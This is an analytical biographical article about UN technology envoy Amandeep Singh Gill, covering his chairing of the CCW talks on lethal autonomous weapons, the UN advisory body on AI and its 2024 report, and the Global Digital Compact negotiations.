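# Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, and the UN's advisory body on AI

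## Gill's diplomatic career and the autonomous weapons talks he chaired

Amandeep Singh Gill is an Indian diplomat who became the UN Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology in 2022 and has led the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies since January 2025. He came to AI through arms control, chairing the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2017 and 2018. The UN uses that term for weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, though states still dispute the exact definition.

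Gill studied electronics and electrical communications engineering at Panjab University in Chandigarh and joined the Indian diplomatic service in 1992. He served in Tehran, Colombo and Geneva, and spent much of his career on disarmament and strategic technology. While a diplomat, he earned a doctorate at King's College London on nuclear learning in multilateral forums, or how states revise their views on nuclear weapons through long exposure to one another's arguments. From 2016 to 2018 he was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body of 65 states that works by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. In the autonomous weapons talks, he put more effort into developing a shared vocabulary than into treaty text, an approach consistent with his doctoral research.

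### Who decides what at the UN

Gill has worked in three kinds of UN process, and the power to decide lies with different people in each.

The states that have joined a treaty set the mandate for its meetings, choose a chair from among their own diplomats, pay for the meetings and adopt the results under rules they wrote. UN staff provide the rooms and paperwork, and the Secretary-General may urge a result but has no vote.

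The Secretary-General can appoint an envoy or convene a panel of experts without a vote by states, as he did with the advisory body on AI on which Gill later sat. Such a panel can recommend whatever its members agree on, but governments don't have to act on its advice.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. A majority (two thirds on important questions) can set up a new body, give it a mandate and a budget, or open negotiations even if some states object, though diplomats usually prefer to settle a text without a vote. Such Assembly resolutions are recommendations to governments and, unlike treaties, do not bind them.

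### Why the talks took place under the CCW

The autonomous weapons talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The members decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a result.

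Human rights forums in Geneva had taken up remotely controlled weapons first, in 2012 and 2013. In the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle*, Gill explained why the CCW became the preferred venue (United Nations, 2018). States can add a new protocol without reopening the treaty. The convention is part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which includes the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and this attracted governments worried that the law would be weakened. It also allows for military necessity, so states with very different views could start talking. All the countries with established or emerging strength in AI had also joined, and Gill listed eleven, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel and India.

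The talks include all the countries best able to build autonomous weapons. Because decisions require consensus, any one of these countries can block a measure the others support.

Informal meetings of experts ran from 2014 to 2016 under French and then German ambassadors. In December 2016 the CCW's members replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which had a formal mandate, and made Gill its chair. Most UN groups of that name are small and closed, but Mary Wareham notes in *Report on Activities* (2018) that the CCW's group is open to all interested states, UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered NGOs. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that wants a ban, and her reports are partisan but detailed records of who said what.

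The new group almost didn't meet. States had planned two weeks of talks for 2017, beginning in April. The CCW's president, the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, postponed the opening session to August and then cancelled it because members had not paid their dues. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2017), Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. Brazil paid its debt later that year, in time for the group to meet for one week in November. At that meeting, Brazil called for a ban on autonomous weapons for the first time.

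### The 2017 and 2018 sessions

Eighty-six countries came to Geneva for the talks on 13 November 2017. Gill had circulated a "food-for-thought paper", three pages of broad questions about the technology, its military effects and its legal and ethical implications, and he set aside time for delegations to respond. Such a paper commits nobody, and it allows a chair to choose the questions before any state has a text to defend. Four panels of outside experts filled much of the rest of the week, and one speaker, Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind, told delegates that his company supported a ban. Gill tried to keep the panels on emerging technologies in general, but Wareham noted that both speakers and states kept returning to the weapons.

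By the end of the week, 22 states supported a ban. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States strongly opposed discussing even politically binding measures. France and Germany wanted a compromise, a non-binding political declaration followed by a code of conduct. When Gill released his draft report on the Friday, most states complained that it lacked ambition and urgency. He replied that from a national perspective he shared their disappointment, but that it could sharpen the discussion the next year, when there would be time for policy. The states adopted the report by consensus at about seven that evening.

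Its two substantive conclusions were that the CCW is the appropriate framework for the issue and that international humanitarian law applies fully to the potential development and use of these weapons. Gill called the agreement on the law an important early assurance but conceded that it did not settle whether states needed new rules.

The report could be that short because Gill put the disagreements in a separate chair's summary. Every state had to accept every line of the conclusions, but the summary was issued under Gill's responsibility alone, so it could record opposing views without any delegation having to give way. Gill described it as a device "to capture the diversity of views without blocking progress on substance". However, a position that appears only in a chair's summary does not bind any state.

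The group met twice in 2018, from 9 to 13 April and from 27 to 31 August. Delegations spent much of the time debating what exactly the talks were about. Some thought a working definition essential, others thought the lack of one no obstacle, and they could not agree on whether autonomous weapons already existed. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows why the question was hard with the example of an anti-tank artillery shell that one delegation presented. The shell releases two munitions, each with heat and radar sensors that scan an area 200 metres across. Each munition fires if its sensors find a target and otherwise destroys itself, and nobody can recall it after release. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries, and the presenter argued that because it was precise, it did less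 damage than a traditional explosive warhead.

Some of the descriptions of lethal autonomous weapons that delegations proposed would cover the shell, such as a system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Another was limited to unmanned systems "other than ammunition", which would exclude it. The group concluded that technical features alone might not be enough to distinguish these weapons, since autonomy comes in degrees and one weapon can have a lot of it in one function and none in another, so it turned to the role humans play.

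Here Gill used a set of slides. The best known, which delegates called the "sunrise slide", showed the points in a weapon's life at which people can control it. The version from the April session, in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), had four stages, from research to use. Some delegations wanted to include the political decisions before research and the assessment after use, and by August the list had six stages. The right-hand column below draws on what delegations said each stage should involve.

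| Stage | What people would do |
|---|---|
| 0. Political direction before development | Set national policy on such weapons and decide whether to procure them |
| 1. Research and development | Design the hardware and software so that an operator can later intervene |
| 2. Testing, evaluation and certification | Show that forces can use the weapon lawfully, and review its legality |
| 3. Deployment, training, command and control | Train the troops, set and adjust the mission, keep up a communication link, even an intermittent one |
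| 4. Use and abort | Understand the situation and override the weapon if necessary |
| 5. Post-use assessment | Examine what the weapon did and establish who is accountable |

The slide shifted the argument from whether a human is "in the loop" at the moment of firing to how much control people have over a weapon's whole life. A line on it indicated that national rules could cover every stage, while international rules might reach only some. This was a contestable point for a chair to put in a diagram, since much of the states' argument was about the reach of international rules.

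Another slide listed the terms delegations were using for the human role: four verbs (maintaining, ensuring, exerting, preserving), six qualifiers from "substantive" to "minimum indispensable extent of", and eight nouns, including control, judgment, supervision and responsibility. These can be combined into 192 phrases. According to Wareham, virtually every state that spoke in April agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force, but the slide suggests how much they could still disagree about what that meant.

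### The guiding principles

The August session ended with ten "possible guiding principles", which the states affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The principles fall into four groups.

- **Law.** International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, and a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use.
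- **Responsibility.** Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.
- **Safeguards.** States should consider hacking, false data, theft by terrorists and proliferation when they acquire such weapons, and should assess and reduce risks throughout design, testing and deployment.
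- **Approach.** States should consider how the technology might help uphold the law of war, should avoid describing machines as if they were people, and should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue.

The principles on responsibility matter most. They require that some human answer for what a weapon does, but not that a human approve each attack or be able to stop one. Elsewhere in the report the states agreed that human responsibility "could extend to intervention in the operation of a weapon", but only if the law made it necessary and as far as possible or feasible, so the anti-tank shell would still meet the principles.

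In 2019, when Gill was no longer chair, the group added an eleventh principle to close some of that gap. Under this principle, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. The quality and extent of that interaction should depend on the operational context and the characteristics of the weapon as a whole.

The 2018 report left undecided what to do with the principles and listed four options. States could negotiate a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They could make a political declaration on human control and accountability. They could continue discussing human-machine interaction and share good practice on existing obligations, such as legal reviews of new weapons. Or they could take no further legal action, on the view that humanitarian law already covers the matter. The only step the group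 could recommend was to meet for another ten days in 2019.

### The dispute over a ban

Wareham's count of positions in April 2018, when 84 countries attended, shows the obstacle. Twenty-six states supported a ban, including China, whose delegation told the campaign when asked that it meant a ban on use, not on development or production. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new international law. About two dozen other states, mostly European, saw no need to conclude new law at that time. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 members, had called for a binding instrument as a bloc, but the campaign based its tally of 26 on national statements. The campaign listed India, Gill's own country, neither among the states for a ban nor among those against new law.

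The campaign had wanted a protocol banning the weapons by the end of 2019, and it called 2017 a "lost year". It cited as precedent the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which CCW members adopted before any army used them. Before the April session it urged governments to resist any measure short of a binding instrument. To the complaint that nobody could yet say what human control meant, it replied that states should settle that while negotiating the treaty. This was its main disagreement with Gill, who wanted common understandings first and thought the rest could follow.

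Article 36, a British organisation that belongs to the campaign, examined each principle in its *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). In it, Richard Moyes observed that no state had ever argued that humanitarian law did not apply to these weapons, so agreeing that it did resolved no dispute. He added that the agreement drew attention away from human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside armed conflict. Moyes found the eleventh principle useful, though only as "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere". He also noted that France and Germany, which had promised to work for a political declaration, had attached the eleven principles to a declaration by a group called the Alliance for Multilateralism. This let them say they had kept their promise with a text written to guide further talks, and it is the most concrete evidence that principles were standing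 in for rules.

Moyes's worry about accountability also applies to the sunrise slide. Delegations had argued that spreading human control over many stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability runs through all of them. Article 36 feared that if enough people shared in a decision, none of them might end up responsible. It also feared that a commander might be formally accountable for a weapon with so much freedom of action that nobody could reasonably hold him responsible for the result. The principles do not resolve this, because they affirm accountability without specifying how much a person must know or be able to control for accountability to be meaningful.

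In his defence, Gill argued that a chair should build on what states can agree on. In the United Nations magazine at the end of 2018, he presented the principles, and the report's "building blocks" on definitions, human-machine interaction and technology review, as material states could use for any of the four options, including a binding one. He called the August outcome "a plus for the multilateral ethic at a challenging moment for global cooperation". His argument is hard to fault as an account of what a chair could do, because five states openly opposed new law and the rules let any one of them block it. Insisting on a treaty in 2018 would probably have produced no text at all. The argument is weaker as a theory of how a treaty comes about, because the states that opposed new rules could accept the principles while giving up almost nothing, and the principles did not oblige anyone to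 take the next step.

### Where the talks stand now

In 2023 the CCW's members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024 its Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", a draft revised from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the text in September 2025, and that the number had passed 70 by September 2026. That month the group agreed on a set of elements, though in a much weakened report.

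In October 2026 seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations on a protocol in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), written for the advocacy group Lex International. One of the seven was Belgium, which the campaign had listed in 2018 as an opponent of negotiating new law. The Peruvian diplomat due to chair the relevant committee then proposed a slower schedule, with a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on 29 October, which Løvold took as a sign of broad support for international controls on AI weapons.

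A vote like that has no force inside the CCW. The convention's review conference, which meets about every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel, three of the five countries that had rejected new law in 2018, were opposed. States spent the rest of the week on the wording of the mandate, which Løvold (2026) followed almost hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The proposal to negotiate a "protocol" became a proposal for a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and then for an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for states to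 negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

The states adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 but left the instrument's legal status undecided. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" while allowing that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026 but could not compel a treaty meeting to produce one. Any protocol will still need the consent of every member, including Russia and the United States.

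Løvold concluded that governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A group of states did this in 1997, when they wrote a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines after the CCW had produced only modest limits on them. Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty.

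## The UN advisory body on AI and Gill's part in it

In 2018 Gill stopped representing India and went to work for Secretary-General Guterres, who had convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to propose ways for governments, companies and civil society to work together on digital technology. The UN's *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* lists Gill and Jovan Kurbalija of Serbia as joint heads of the panel's secretariat. The panel had 20 members, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, and its co-chairs were Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese company Alibaba.

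The panel met in person three times between September 2018 and April 2019. Its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), proposed three possible structures for global digital cooperation. According to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, Guterres based his June 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on the report. The roadmap contained the first proposal for a UN advisory body on AI, which was formed more than three years later.

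In the meantime Gill ran the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR), a health project at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also appointed him to a group of 24 experts who drafted its recommendation on the ethics of AI, as India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel* reported. He became Envoy on Technology in June 2022. The Secretary-General's office credited him in its notice of the appointment, *Mr. Amandeep Singh Gill of India*, with helping to secure consensus recommendations on "regulating" AI in autonomous weapons. This overstated the result, since the 2018 principles did not regulate anything.

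### What the envoy controls

In a 2023 Carnegie Council interview, *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*, Gill described his post as "the focal point within the UN system for technology issues", a single point of contact for companies and campaigners who find the UN bewildering. The envoy also tries to get UN agencies with separate mandates to work together. For instance, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) leads on connectivity and the UN Development Programme on digital development. Gill agreed with his interviewer, the ethicist Wendell Wallach, that he was not in charge of such bodies. He also does not run the UN's data centres or its cybersecurity.

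The envoy cannot give orders to an agency or adopt rules, but he can prepare initiatives for the Secretary-General to launch. The advisory body was one of these. In June 2023 Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency* described Gill as leading the UN's efforts to set it up. A watchdog agency would instead need the agreement of member states.

### How the UN chose the members

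The UN's call for nominations, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, was open to anyone. People could nominate themselves, and governments could also put names forward. The UN asked for expertise in governing AI or in a field that uses it, and promised a balance of regions, sexes, ages and disciplines. Nominations closed on 31 August 2023. In a separate call, the UN invited papers of about 2,000 words for a "planning committee" to read before the first meeting, but did not say who sat on the committee.

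The UN received more than 2,000 nominations, and on 26 October 2023 Guterres announced 39 members from 33 countries. They included ministers and officials from Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and Brazil, professors from China, South Africa and Finland, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics in Rome, and the head of a Pakistani digital rights group. Five worked for technology companies: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face.

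The advisory body's members came from 33 countries, but their employers were somewhat less diverse. The official list, the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), gives James Manyika of Google as Zimbabwean, Mira Murati of OpenAI as Albanian and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft as a New Zealander. All three held senior posts at American companies.

UN accounts differ on who chose the members. Under the body's terms of reference, reprinted in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Secretary-General selected them. But according to *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023), a senior UN official told reporters the day before the announcement that the envoy's office had selected them, with input from UNESCO and other UN organisations. The two accounts are compatible if Gill's office drew up the list and Guterres approved it, which is how such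 appointments often work. Neither account explains how the office narrowed 2,000 names to 39, or how much of the selection Gill did himself.

### What Gill and his office did

Gill was one of the 39. The terms of reference provided for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", and his is the only name on the official list without a country beside it. UNU-CPR, a research centre of the United Nations University, also wrote of 38 experts. He was therefore probably the member secretary, though none of these documents gives him that title. There was a precedent, since he and Kurbalija had sat ex officio on the digital cooperation panel as heads of the secretariat.

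He did not chair the body. Its co-chairs were Manyika and Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when the body began. Its co-rapporteurs, who are usually responsible for a group's text, were Ian Bremmer, founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University.

The body's small secretariat was based in Gill's office. Eleven governments, including those of Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, paid for the work, as did the European Union, the organisation of French-speaking countries and the Omidyar Network Fund. The donor list does not include the United States, China or any technology company. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a data scientist at UNU-CPR, coordinated research for the members.

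The advisory body moved quickly for the UN, first meeting on 27 October 2023 and publishing an interim report in December. The report set out five guiding principles, including that AI governance should serve the public interest and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law, and listed functions that an international system might need. The members spent the first half of 2024 consulting. They held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts, on subjects from agriculture to faith, and received over 250 written submissions. They met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore and held more than a hundred discussions online.

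Gill's office did much of this work. It made its own visits to China, Brussels and Paris, and ran two surveys at the body's request. One asked 348 experts in 68 countries about risks, and the other asked 121 experts about opportunities. Most invitations went to people the office and the members already knew, so the results do not represent experts in general. The second survey closed on 21 August 2024, four weeks before the final report came out, too late to shape much of it. Gill also helped present the work publicly. The World Governments Summit's *H.E. Amandeep Gill* lists him on a panel in February 2024 with Artigas and two other members.

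The final report's authorship is harder to establish. The members say only that it "has many authors", and they thank UN staff for frank assessments of what the organisation can and cannot do. They do not say who drafted which part or what Gill argued for. His staff very likely handled the text at some stage, given where the secretariat sat, but that is an inference. The documents provide strong evidence of his role in setting up and running the body, but only weak evidence of his influence on its conclusions.

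### The final report

The body released *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024, just before a UN summit where leaders were due to adopt an agreement on digital technology. The members identified three gaps in how the world governs AI.

The gap in representation is that most countries have no part in the main discussions. The members examined seven initiatives from outside the UN, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the declaration from the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Seven countries were party to all of them, while 118, including 48 of Africa's 54 states, were party to none.

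A UN press release (2024) put the figure of seven first, but that figure is weak evidence of exclusion. One of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. The figure of 118 is better evidence, although the sample left out UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions, where every state had a say.

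The coordination gap arises because separate initiatives could divide the world into incompatible systems of rules, and because many UN agencies deal with AI but none covers all of it. Compliance is often voluntary, which leaves an implementation gap between what governments and companies promise and what they do.

To close these gaps the members made seven recommendations.

1. **A scientific panel.** Independent experts, serving as volunteers, would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, risks and uncertainties. They would add quarterly digests on AI for development and special reports when new risks emerged.
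2. **A policy dialogue.** Governments would meet twice a year, with companies and civil society, to compare their rules and discuss the panel's findings. They could also share, voluntarily, news of AI incidents that had overwhelmed a national agency.
3. **A standards exchange.** The main standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, without agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps.
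4. **A capacity development network.** Training centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region, would teach officials about AI governance and share computing power and data with researchers who lack them.
5. **A global fund.** Governments and companies would give money, computing time, data and models, and a board independent of any one donor would distribute them. A modest fund could pay for training small models, for example to teach farmers in their own language. It would not try to match the computing power of the richest companies.
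6. **A data framework.** A body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law would start work on shared principles for training data, standards for recording where data came from, and model contracts. The framework would also promote data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on terms that its owners set.
7. **An AI office.** A small unit in the UN Secretariat would support the other six proposals and advise the Secretary-General, partly with staff on loan from UN agencies.

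Guterres supported all seven recommendations in a video message, the UN's *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. States later took up some of them, mainly the panel and the dialogue.

By Gill's account, his own office was already a focal point that coordinated agencies and dealt with outside groups. The AI office proposed in the last recommendation would do the same for AI. Gill therefore sat on a body, served by his own staff, that recommended a new office closely resembling his. The members' account of the proposal does not mention whether he stepped aside from the discussion. But nothing in it suggests that he pushed for the idea, and the other proposals would have needed some staff wherever the UN put them.

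The report records what the members call a "majority consensus". This was looser than the consensus of the weapons talks, because the members affirmed broad agreement without committing to every point. That probably allowed 39 people from rival countries and companies to finish in a year. But the report records no dissents, so readers can't tell from it which proposals Gill or any other member would have dropped.

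### Why the body did not recommend an agency

The terms of reference invited the body's members to advise on the "functions, form, and timelines" for an international AI agency. Gill told Henshall in October 2023 that if states had the political will to create one by the 2024 summit, the members' advice could guide its design.

For the time being, the members decided against an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They said that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. More evidence could settle whether an agency is needed, but evidence alone will not persuade governments that do not want to pay.

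The members also considered the usual comparisons with other international bodies. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency, states accept inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear power. This works because nuclear weapons need particular materials, cost a great deal and are hard to hide, and because states control most of the infrastructure. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide, and companies hold many of the most powerful systems. The UN's civil aviation agency can separate civilian from military uses, which is not possible with general-purpose AI. The members admired how CERN, the European physics laboratory, pools money and talent, but thought AI research needed to be more spread out. They were more encouraged by the Financial Action Task Force, which is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another's controls on money-laundering,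 and a country that ignores its recommendations damages its reputation.

The members named developments that might change their minds: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the prospect of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". An agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents and check that states kept their obligations. The members acknowledged that AI moves so fast that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late. They proposed that the scientific panel monitor for these developments in the meantime. But neither the panel nor the dialogue could make a company hand over information, and reports of incidents would be voluntary, so any warning would depend on what developers chose to publish or what outsiders could find out.

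### Objections to the body

The presence of company executives drew attention at once. Gizmodo's *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help It Figure Out How Risky AI* led with it, and reporters at the briefing asked the UN official about conflicts of interest. The official replied that "impartiality will come about organically" from putting various interests around one table. This is a weak safeguard because balance among members can stop one company from dominating but does little about an interest that several members share, such as avoiding binding rules. The terms of reference contain no rule on conflicts of interest.

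Gill's own defence was more practical. In an interview with Peltz (2023), *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*, he said that the UN had deliberately mixed sectors because it struggles to involve companies, civil society and technologists meaningfully. In TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill* (September 2024), he also argued that company people who leave a meeting convinced that something is a problem may quietly fix it, even if they would never put it in writing for fear of prompting regulation. That may well be true, but outsiders have no way to check whether companies fixed anything.

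The members wrote in their report that AI is too important to leave to market forces and that a few developers should not decide for everyone. But none of the seven recommendations would place a binding duty on developers. The executives may have influenced that, but the reluctance of governments would explain it just as well. The same complaint came up in 2026 about a separate commission that the ITU was convening, which Common Dreams described as full of Big Tech executives.

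Henshall observed at the launch that the body would have "little power itself". In the Peltz interview, Gill answered such doubts by saying that the UN can tie commitments on AI to human rights treaties that governments have already signed. If an AI system shuts out a community, he said, its government has a duty under those treaties to act, and this creates "a kind of compliance pressure". His argument holds for harms that the treaties already cover, but it is weaker on matters such as the safety testing of new models, where there is no treaty to invoke. Gill told TIME that the "accountability gap" grows when commitments are only voluntary, and most of what the body proposed was voluntary.

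The report says little about severe risks. The members wrote that they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks because they did not know whether the optimistic or the pessimistic forecasts were more likely. In a survey by Gill's office that covered fourteen kinds of harm, experts were most worried about damage to information and states' use of AI in war. They were least worried about AI systems acting in unintended ways, alone or with one another. But the survey question covered only the 18 months from May 2024, which favours harms that have already begun. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, was on the body, but the report does not show whether he was satisfied with its focus. The report does suggest that the new AI office start by helping countries to spell out their risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

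The body's work also risked overlapping with other efforts. When it began, the G7 was preparing a code of conduct for AI and Britain was about to host its safety summit. Months earlier, Wallach had asked Gill whether people should build AI governance outside the UN, given how slow it is. Gill answered that no other forum includes every country, and that good rules in one region do little for the next billion people to come online elsewhere. He granted that UN processes are slow and that the organisation still reflects the world of 1945. He also said its agencies might be competing for funds and producing similar ideas without working together.

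As a remedy, the advisory body's members proposed an AI office, which they called the "glue" between existing efforts. UN member states were less keen on giving this coordinating role to a single office. According to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, when they set up the scientific panel in 2025, they were unwilling to give its secretariat to the office that Gill by then led and turned instead to a working group of many UN agencies.

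## The Global Digital Compact and the UN bodies on AI that followed

The scientific panel and the policy dialogue that the advisory body recommended now exist because states wrote both into the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. World leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024, three days after the advisory body released its final report. The compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider agreement on international cooperation.

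A UN compact is a set of political commitments. Diplomats negotiate it line by line, as they would a treaty, but parliaments don't have to ratify it and governments that ignore it break no law. Companies and campaign groups can endorse it too. Guterres proposed the Compact in a 2021 reform report, the year before he appointed Gill, so Gill did not choose its form. In a 2023 interview with DW Akademie, the German broadcaster's media development arm, Gill described the goal as agreement on approaches, principles and "objectives leading to concrete actions".

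The usual argument for such soft law is that states can agree on it quickly. The South Centre (2024), a research organisation of developing countries, thought a binding agreement on rights in data and AI was unlikely soon, and expected negotiations to be slow even if the UN began them. Soft law also suited Gill's habit, from the weapons talks, of starting with what states could already accept.

### From consultation to adoption

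Member states ran the negotiation. In October 2022 the president of the General Assembly put the ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda in charge, and a year later Zambia replaced Rwanda, according to the UN's timeline, *Global Digital Compact*. Gill described the UN's role as that of a secretariat.

His office mostly gathered ideas from outside government. Its public consultation closed on 30 April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. Gill also took an outline to an ITU conference in Bucharest, where he told eTrade for all that the Compact would cover issues from connectivity to disinformation and cooperation on AI. World Politics Review doubted that the consultation would achieve much, because UN officials and the heads of big technology companies didn't understand each other. The two ambassadors held eight thematic sessions of their own in the first half of 2023, including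 one on AI.

In April 2024, five months before the advisory body's final report, Sweden and Zambia released a 13-page first draft of the compact. CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* shows that the draft already included a scientific panel on AI, a yearly dialogue, and an office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate work on digital technology. The body's interim report of December 2023 may well have shaped the draft, but others had also proposed a panel, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group. Minkara (2026), on the website of the UN's Washington information centre, therefore oversimplifies in calling the panel the direct product of the body's recommendation.

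The body tried to influence the later drafts. In July 2024 Gill gave key players a summary of its unfinished report, according to an observer quoted in *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024). The negotiations were deadlocked at the time, and China, Russia and the United States all rejected the current text. A confidential American paper called any proposal for new panels, funds or processes on AI "premature", since several UN agencies already worked on the subject. Lynch noted that member states had never explicitly asked Guterres to build a system for governing AI, or agreed to pay for one.

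States kept the panel and the dialogue in the final text, which is excerpted in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. They also promised to help developing countries build, use and govern AI, and to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. In *Global Digital Compact*, written after the adoption, Gill (2024) called this the "first truly universal agreement" on governing AI internationally. That fairly describes who took part, but the content is thinner, because the commitments don't specify what a developer must test or which systems a government should forbid.

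The advisory body's seven recommendations fared unevenly.

| Recommendation | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted in the Compact, and set up in August 2025 |
| Policy dialogue | Adopted, but with meetings about once a year instead of twice |
| Standards exchange | Weakened to a call for standards bodies to work together |
| Capacity development network | Weakened to a general promise of help; Guterres announced a network in July 2026 |
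| Global fund | Postponed; states asked for financing options, and Guterres announced a fund in July 2026 |
| Data framework | Weakened to a working group on data governance |
| AI office | Broadened into an office for all digital technology, which opened in January 2025 |

The least expensive recommendations gained the most support. The advisory body first wanted a start-up fund of $1 billion and cut the figure to $100 million in its draft report, but Lynch found that states did not agree on whether to have a fund at all.

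### The charge of centralisation

The sharpest dispute over Gill's office was about the internet more than AI. On 19 June 2023 Gill told a European conference on internet governance that digital cooperation involves three groups: governments, companies and civil society. This left out the "technical community", the engineers and organisations that write the internet's standards and manage its names and addresses. CircleID's *UN Global Digital Compact Faces Criticism for Overlooking Technical Experts* (2023) reports the reply of the heads of ICANN, which coordinates domain names, and of the address registries for North America and the Asia-Pacific. They pointed out that UN agreements since 2005 had treated engineers as a separate group. If engineers were counted as civil society, they would lose their separate place in decisions about a system they run.

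Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, disagreed and thought it was harmful to make the UN a "Boogeyman". Mackey (2023) passed on his response to an ICANN mailing list.

A year later the objection had broadened. On 1 July 2024, 37 people, including Tim Berners-Lee, inventor of the World Wide Web, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, wrote to Guterres and Gill in a personal capacity. In the letter, reproduced on an ICANN mailing list (2024), they argued that the internet has no centre of control because each network joins for its own reasons, and that a hierarchy over technical matters would erode this design. They accepted that governments must deal with online abuses, but wrote that some proposals for the Compact could "be read to mandate more centralized governance" and that engineers had had only weak ways to take part.

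Much of the pressure for central control came from governments. In June 2024 China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, proposed amendments giving governments at the UN a "leading role" in internet governance. The draft that followed endorsed both "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches". At the UN, "multilateral" means among governments, while "multistakeholder" includes engineers, companies and civil society. Jordan Carter of Australia's domain registry flagged the passage as a possible "fishhook" on the mailing list where *GDC Rev 2* (2024) was posted.

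Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, who signed the letter, blamed Gill directly, telling Lynch that the envoy wanted to "seize control of the process" and centralise governance in the UN. Supporters of the ITU and UNESCO also suspected him of seeking authority over their agencies. A coalition of digital rights groups said the July draft gave the Secretary-General too much power and did too little to protect privacy.

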